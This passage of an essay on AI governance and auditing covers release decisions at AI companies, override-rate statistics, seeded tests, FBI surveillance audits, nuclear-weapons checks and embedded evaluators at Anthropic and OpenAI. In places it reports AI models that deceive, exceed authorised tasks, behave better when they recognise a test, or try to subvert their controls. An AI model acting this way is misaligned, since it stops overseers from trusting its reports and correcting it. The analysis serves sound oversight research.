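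Shariff has not yet tested any of this, and a single number may seem more precise than it is. But the main point doesn't depend on the number. A company can require that the person whose decisions an agent would take over approve any change to the agent's objectives or permissions. In the example, the department head would have to agree to the $50,000 limit.

### Who decides whether to release an AI model

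The companies that develop the most capable AI models decide whether to train a model, whether to use it internally, and whether to release it. They can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already done.

#### Company leaders and safety staff

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

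The staff knew the model better than any outsider could have, and they were available before the release. The case also shows that a company can hold back its own product during a commercial race. But the public is much less likely to hear about it when leaders overrule a warning. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a group of staff makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. The staff's position is therefore much like that of the FDA's advisers, except that the people they advise also pay them.

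Leaders and staff don't always agree. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successor. Anthropic itself is adopting a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which attributes the shorter period partly to investor pressure. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which is a reason to want a common rule and not to rely on any one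 company's leader to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this objection to Amodei in particular, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

#### Boards

A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive, so in principle it can stop a release. OpenAI's board used that power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute showed that a board's legal power has little effect if employees and investors won't accept its decision, although this dispute wasn't about releasing a particular model.

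OpenAI later gave a board committee authority to delay releases over safety concerns. Anthropic set up a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of its board. Both measures add some independence, but directors still work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to check.

#### Governments

A government has a better claim than an AI company to decide for people who neither work for the company nor own its shares. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the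 government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice.

The government clearly had the power to refuse, but it was hard to hold the government accountable for how it used that power. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. The government's independence was also in doubt, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the June action, but outsiders can't check without knowing the criteria.

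A more formal system can fail in the opposite way. In comments on one proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a government centre would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The finance manager's one-hour timer works the same way, except that the manager can object. The institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

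Other proposals include a veto. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would let the government stop or discourage companies from releasing models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have a similar power, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

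#### Amodei's proposal and "regulatory capture"

Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development, including the power to block training as well as releases. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

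Requiring approval before training would cover dangers that requiring it only before release misses, because a company can use a model internally for months, and thieves can steal it, before any customer sees it. But approval before training would demand more competence from the officials who decide, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to judge from the planned computing power, the behaviour of earlier models and the company's security, and they would probably approve more dangerous models and block more safe ones.

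David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had been accused of this for supporting regulation.

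Whether Sacks is right about the costs depends on which models and companies the law covers. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. If the November plan kept those limits, a start-up or a business adapting a small model would be exempt. However, safety advocates warn that small models can also be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards.

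Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with these passages, although he considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. Both provisions weaken the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking a law to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite.

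Capture could still happen later and less visibly. Officials who decide whether a training run is safe will need expertise that is concentrated in a handful of companies, and they will often have worked for one or hope to. Exempting small firms would not change that. Splitting the decision, as the flood plan did, would help more. Congress could define the dangers that justify a refusal, a well-staffed agency could apply the definition to each model and publish its reasons, and a court could hear the company's appeal while the model stayed blocked.

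## Auditing the people who decide

A well-staffed agency that publishes its reasons could still be approving dangerous AI models without reading the files. Finding out requires an audit of its decisions, which has to establish separately whether the holder authorised the action, whether the holder considered it, and whether the decision was right.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. A Utah judge who approves a warrant within 60 seconds has authorised the search but probably hasn't considered it. The decision may still be right if the application happened to be sound. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a less obvious case. It concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic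 had relied partly on a small survey about use of the model, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problems with Anthropic's evidence.

### What to record

| Question | Records it needs | What they leave open |
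|---|---|---|
| Did the holder authorise it? | The exact request, the approval tied to it, and the action that followed | Whether the holder read the request |
| Did the holder consider it? | What the holder saw, the time spent, and reasons written before the outcome was known | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Was it right? | The outcome, and an independent judgment of the same case | Whether the holder was careful or lucky |

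An auditor can check the finance manager's $200,000 transfer by comparing the signed request with the bank's statement. The approval log isn't enough, because a payment that the treasurer made by telephone wouldn't appear in it.

The auditor also needs a record of what the manager saw on screen. In the Bybit theft, the transaction records alone would make the signers look reckless or corrupt, but a record of the false display would suggest that the fault was in the software.

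The time a manager spends on a file is useful to an auditor mainly when it is short, because nobody can read 700 words in 20 seconds. A long time is weaker evidence, since a manager who leaves a file open over lunch will appear to have studied it for an hour.

People have to record their reasons before the outcome is known, because others will judge the decision by how it turned out. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, participants rated a surgeon's decision to operate more favourably if the patient lived, even though the surgeon had known the same facts and odds in both versions. People explaining their decisions after a disaster also have an obvious motive to improve the story. The reasons should be specific enough to check. An auditor can look for a phone record to verify "Called the supplier on the number in the 2019 contract", but has no way to verify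 "reviewed and approved".

Auditing the people who decide doesn't help if they can edit the record. In 2017 the FBI had Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, under surveillance. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, inserted the words "not a source" into an email about Page's past dealings with the CIA. Investigators found the change, and Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020.

Programmers can make edits to a log visible by putting a digital fingerprint of each entry into the next one. If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. The method can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

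### Why an override rate proves little

Many organisations track the *override rate*, the share of proposals that a reviewer refuses or changes. Suppose two reviewers see the same 10,000 proposals, of which 2% are bad. The careful one catches 90% of the bad proposals and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones. The careless one catches 10% and wrongly refuses 2.63%. Both refuse about 278 proposals, so their override rates are almost the same and can't be used to tell them apart.

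| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals refused | 180 | 20 |
| Good proposals refused | 98 | 258 |
| Override rate | 2.78% | 2.78% |
| Bad proposals approved | 20 | 180 |

The two county judges with similar approval rates received different applications, whereas these reviewers receive identical proposals and still have matching override rates. Setting a target for the override rate makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who must refuse 2.5% of proposals can pick them at random.

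A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If it drops from 3% to 0.3% after a software update, either the proposals have improved or the reviewer has stopped checking them.

*Blind re-review* can distinguish the careful reviewer from the careless one. A second person decides a sample of the same cases without knowing what the first reviewer decided or what happened afterwards. About 65% of the careful reviewer's refusals were correct, compared with 7% of the careless one's. Among 300 randomly chosen approvals, the second person could expect to find fewer than one bad proposal if the careful reviewer had approved them, and between five and six if the careless one had.

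The second reviewer must not know the first reviewer's decision, just as a nurse shouldn't hear a colleague's answer before checking a dose. But both reviewers can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty information, so the second also needs a separate source, such as the real supplier's phone number. If the second reviewer uses that source to find an error, it would be unfair to blame the first for missing something that wasn't in the file.

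### Cases with known answers

A *seeded test* avoids much of this difficulty. The company creates a fake invoice, puts it in the manager's queue without warning, and checks whether the manager rejects it. If the manager approves it, the software cancels the payment before any money moves.

If a manager misses a share *m* of forged invoices, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if a manager catches all 59 seeded forgeries, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more takes 299 forgeries without a miss. The number needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate. If the manager misses one, the number needed to rule out 5% rises from 59 to 93.

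If the company tests the manager with one forged invoice per working day, 59 invoices take about 12 weeks and 299 take well over a year, by which time the manager may be working differently. The company also has to count the genuine invoices the manager refuses, because someone who refuses everything will catch every forgery.

By the same arithmetic, a small test gives only a rough estimate. The 17% miss rate of the model that checks Anthropic's coding agent is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

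#### Airport X-rays

Airport screeners are continually given seeded tests. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine displays a message that the threat was artificial, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. The machine also displays a message if the screener misses the threat. Supervisors can use the results to compare screeners' performance on ordinary shifts.

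The tests change the work they measure because they show screeners false bombs far more often than real ones appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Frequent false threats therefore probably help screeners find real ones, but the hit rate measured in the tests applies only while the testing continues.

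Test images can also be easier to spot than real threats, because screeners may come to recognise the pictures in the library and nobody has tried to hide the pictured items from them. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts tested body scanners and hand searches as well as X-rays, so the results aren't directly comparable with scores on test images, but they are a good reason not to rely on inserted images alone.

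A company testing its finance manager has the same problem if every forged invoice comes from a supplier added that morning. Copies of successful real frauds, with the details changed, would be much harder to spot. The software also needs a reliable hidden mark on each test case. The simulated attack that reached NORAD's live screens in November 1979 had no mark that the officers could use.

An AI reviewer may recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main weaknesses of testing a model just before release.

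### Twenty-nine surveillance applications

When the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected foreign agent in the United States, it usually applies to a special court that meets in secret. The target rarely finds out, so a defence lawyer can rarely challenge the application later, as one might with an ordinary search warrant. In 2001, after a series of errors, the FBI began requiring agents to keep a file of documents supporting every fact in the application.

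The Justice Department's inspector general reported in March 2020 on a sample of 29 applications concerning Americans and permanent residents. The FBI couldn't find the files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or facts that the file didn't support. They averaged about 20 problems each, and one had about 65.

The auditors compared applications with files but didn't judge whether any problem would have changed the court's decision. The department later told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, four of which it considered material. A follow-up audit in 2021 found more than 400 breaches of the file procedure in the same applications, and about 180 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications.

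So the authorisations were genuine, and most of the errors were probably minor. But when the judges approved applications, they assumed someone had checked the facts, and often nobody had done so properly.

Even a perfect file wouldn't have prevented the worst failures in the Page case, because a file that supports every sentence in an application doesn't show what the agent left out. In December 2019 the inspector general had found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications to wiretap Page. One omission was his past relationship with the CIA, which might have explained some of his contacts with Russians.

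The department already had many of these warnings. Its own reviewers had examined 42 applications and found about 390 problems in 39 of them, even though field offices learned in advance which applications the reviewers would check and had time to gather documents. FBI headquarters hadn't used the results to look for patterns.

The reforms addressed several of these failures. The FBI announced more than 40 changes, including forms for agents to report information that weakens their case. It set up an internal auditing office, and the department began checking applications for omissions. The court temporarily barred officials under disciplinary review over the Page applications from preparing new ones. In 2024 Congress required applicants to certify that the government's lawyers had received any information that might cast doubt on the application.

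The number of orders under this part of the law fell by about half between 2019 and 2021. Agents may have stopped bringing weak applications, or the paperwork may have discouraged them from bringing good ones. The pandemic also disrupted investigations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reviewing the cases that agents decided not to bring.

### Reliable people and missed checks

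The American military audits the people who handle nuclear weapons as well as their work. Its Personnel Reliability Program screens them medically and psychologically, then monitors them for problems such as heavy drinking. Supervisors can suspend someone from nuclear duties at any time. Under the rules, suspension isn't a punishment, which should make people more willing to admit to a problem, though most officers would still rather avoid it.

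This screening may keep out a dangerous officer, but it does much less to stop competent people from skipping a check because they assume somebody else has done it. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Louisiana. None was supposed to carry a nuclear warhead, but six did. The crew that collected the missiles hadn't inspected them all, the control centre hadn't checked their status, and the bomber's navigator looked only at the six without nuclear warheads.

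The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. Airmen there discovered the warheads about 36 hours after the mistake at Minot. Nobody had authorised moving nuclear weapons, and nobody noticed that the authorisation was missing.

The Air Force removed several commanders and disciplined dozens of airmen. In May 2008 the bomber wing still failed a nuclear security inspection that it knew was coming. Inspectors found one guard playing a game on his phone.

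Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana cheated on the monthly exams that audited their knowledge of matters such as handling launch codes. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used near-perfect scores to decide promotions, so officers shared answers by text message. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that it had found the cheating during an unrelated drug investigation. It eventually implicated about half of the base's roughly 190 launch officers.

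The officers said they had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass. That may well be true, but their commanders could no longer tell who knew the procedures. The Air Force removed nine officers in leadership posts, and the wing commander resigned. It also made the monthly exams pass or fail, which sensibly removed the incentive to get a perfect score. Since the exams hadn't exposed the cheating, surprise tests in a simulator would be a better check than another written exam.

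### Auditing a launch decision

The United States hasn't used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so auditors have no modern launch decision to examine. If a president did order a strike, an audit could establish who had advised what, but too late to save the people the strike killed. The president's judgment is also outside the Personnel Reliability Program, even though the program covers the officer who turns the key.

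Exercises are the nearest substitute. They can show whether officers can reach the president, whether a successor knows what to do, and whether the conference explains the options clearly. An exercise could also include a sudden order to attack without any crisis, to test whether officers ask the questions General Kehler expects.

The person who holds the authority may not take part in an exercise. In an American exercise in 1982, a former secretary of state, William Rogers, played the president while Ronald Reagan observed some of it. This kind of exercise tests the president's staff fairly well, but it reveals little about what the real president would do. Officers may also find it easier to question an order they know is imaginary than a real one from an angry commander in chief.

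Governments can also carry out *nuclear fail-safe reviews*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The federal commission that recommended locks for submarine missiles in 1992 was conducting one, so at least one such review has led to a change. A review can examine locks, warning procedures and training before anyone needs them, but it can't establish whether a president will decide wisely.

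AI makes these reviews harder. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that people could test them adequately. Those assumptions may no longer hold. The organisation also points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert, with clearance to see the same systems.

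Auditors also have no international standard to apply. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on definitions or accountability mechanisms for keeping humans in control of nuclear use. He wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. Governments will be reluctant to let foreigners inspect such systems, so domestic audits with a public summary are more likely.

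### Inspectors general

The auditors who examined the 29 surveillance applications worked inside the department they criticised. A 1978 law gives most federal inspectors general a legal right to their agency's records and requires them to report to Congress twice a year. The president appoints the inspectors general of the largest departments with the Senate's consent, so an official who dislikes an audit can't simply choose another auditor.

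In 2010, the FBI began withholding some kinds of records from the Justice Department's inspector general, and in 2015 the department's lawyers largely supported the FBI's position. Congress passed a law in 2016 to restore access. The attorney general can still stop an investigation to protect certain sensitive information, but must explain the decision in writing, and Congress is notified.

The larger weakness is that inspectors general can be removed. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 at once without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. An auditor with strong legal protection can therefore still lose the post, even when a court finds the dismissal unlawful.

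### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of an inspector general, and until recently outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing then is too late because a model may do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't assess by testing the model.

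Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access. Six METR staff can use company laptops and many internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who work for a government that can punish the bank, METR works under an agreement with Anthropic.

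Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

#### What redactions remove

Two METR publications from 5 November show what outside evaluators can achieve under such terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An evaluator meant only to reassure the public would have been unlikely to publish the second conclusion.

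The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was more seriously limited because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its rivals' work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it couldn't discuss.

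Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would help its rivals use it. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations. Showing the unredacted report to a second independent group would help, because that group could check METR's reading without making the secrets public.

#### OpenAI's pilot

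Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it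 says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The pilot also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If the worst behaviour appears in one of those, the published report will omit it. The full findings will still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers.

In a larger project, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), don't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but also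 gives it some control over the testimony of its own critics. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none had access to the company's Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

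Von Arx's objection is strong. Records of the formal process can show whether someone authorised a release, but to learn whether managers considered a warning or ignored it, an evaluator needs the informal messages and a private conversation with the person who gave the warning.

#### Money, secrecy and time

Evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and Transluce isn't taking any for the pilot. Both still need the company's models and computers, and a company that dislikes a report could offer less access next time. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contract work.

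An inspector general has a much better legal position than evaluators of AI companies, because Congress granted the access and an agency can't lawfully end it over a critical report. A similar law for AI companies would let evaluators keep their access after criticising a company. It should also limit publication delays and let evaluators choose their own staff, subject to security checks.

More access wouldn't solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is partly premature because companies make few precise, verifiable safety claims and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. An auditor can check whether a form was complete or an invoice was forged, but there is no agreed right answer to whether a model is safe. Seeded tests can therefore cover only parts of that judgment,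 such as whether staff notice a dangerous behaviour deliberately trained into a test model.

Audits also take time. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months later. Its finding about the early warning threshold can improve the company's next decision, but it came too late to change how Anthropic used those models in the summer. Before an irreversible step, such as letting people download a model, the evaluators would need to finish their work, and whoever can block the step would need to see their full findings.
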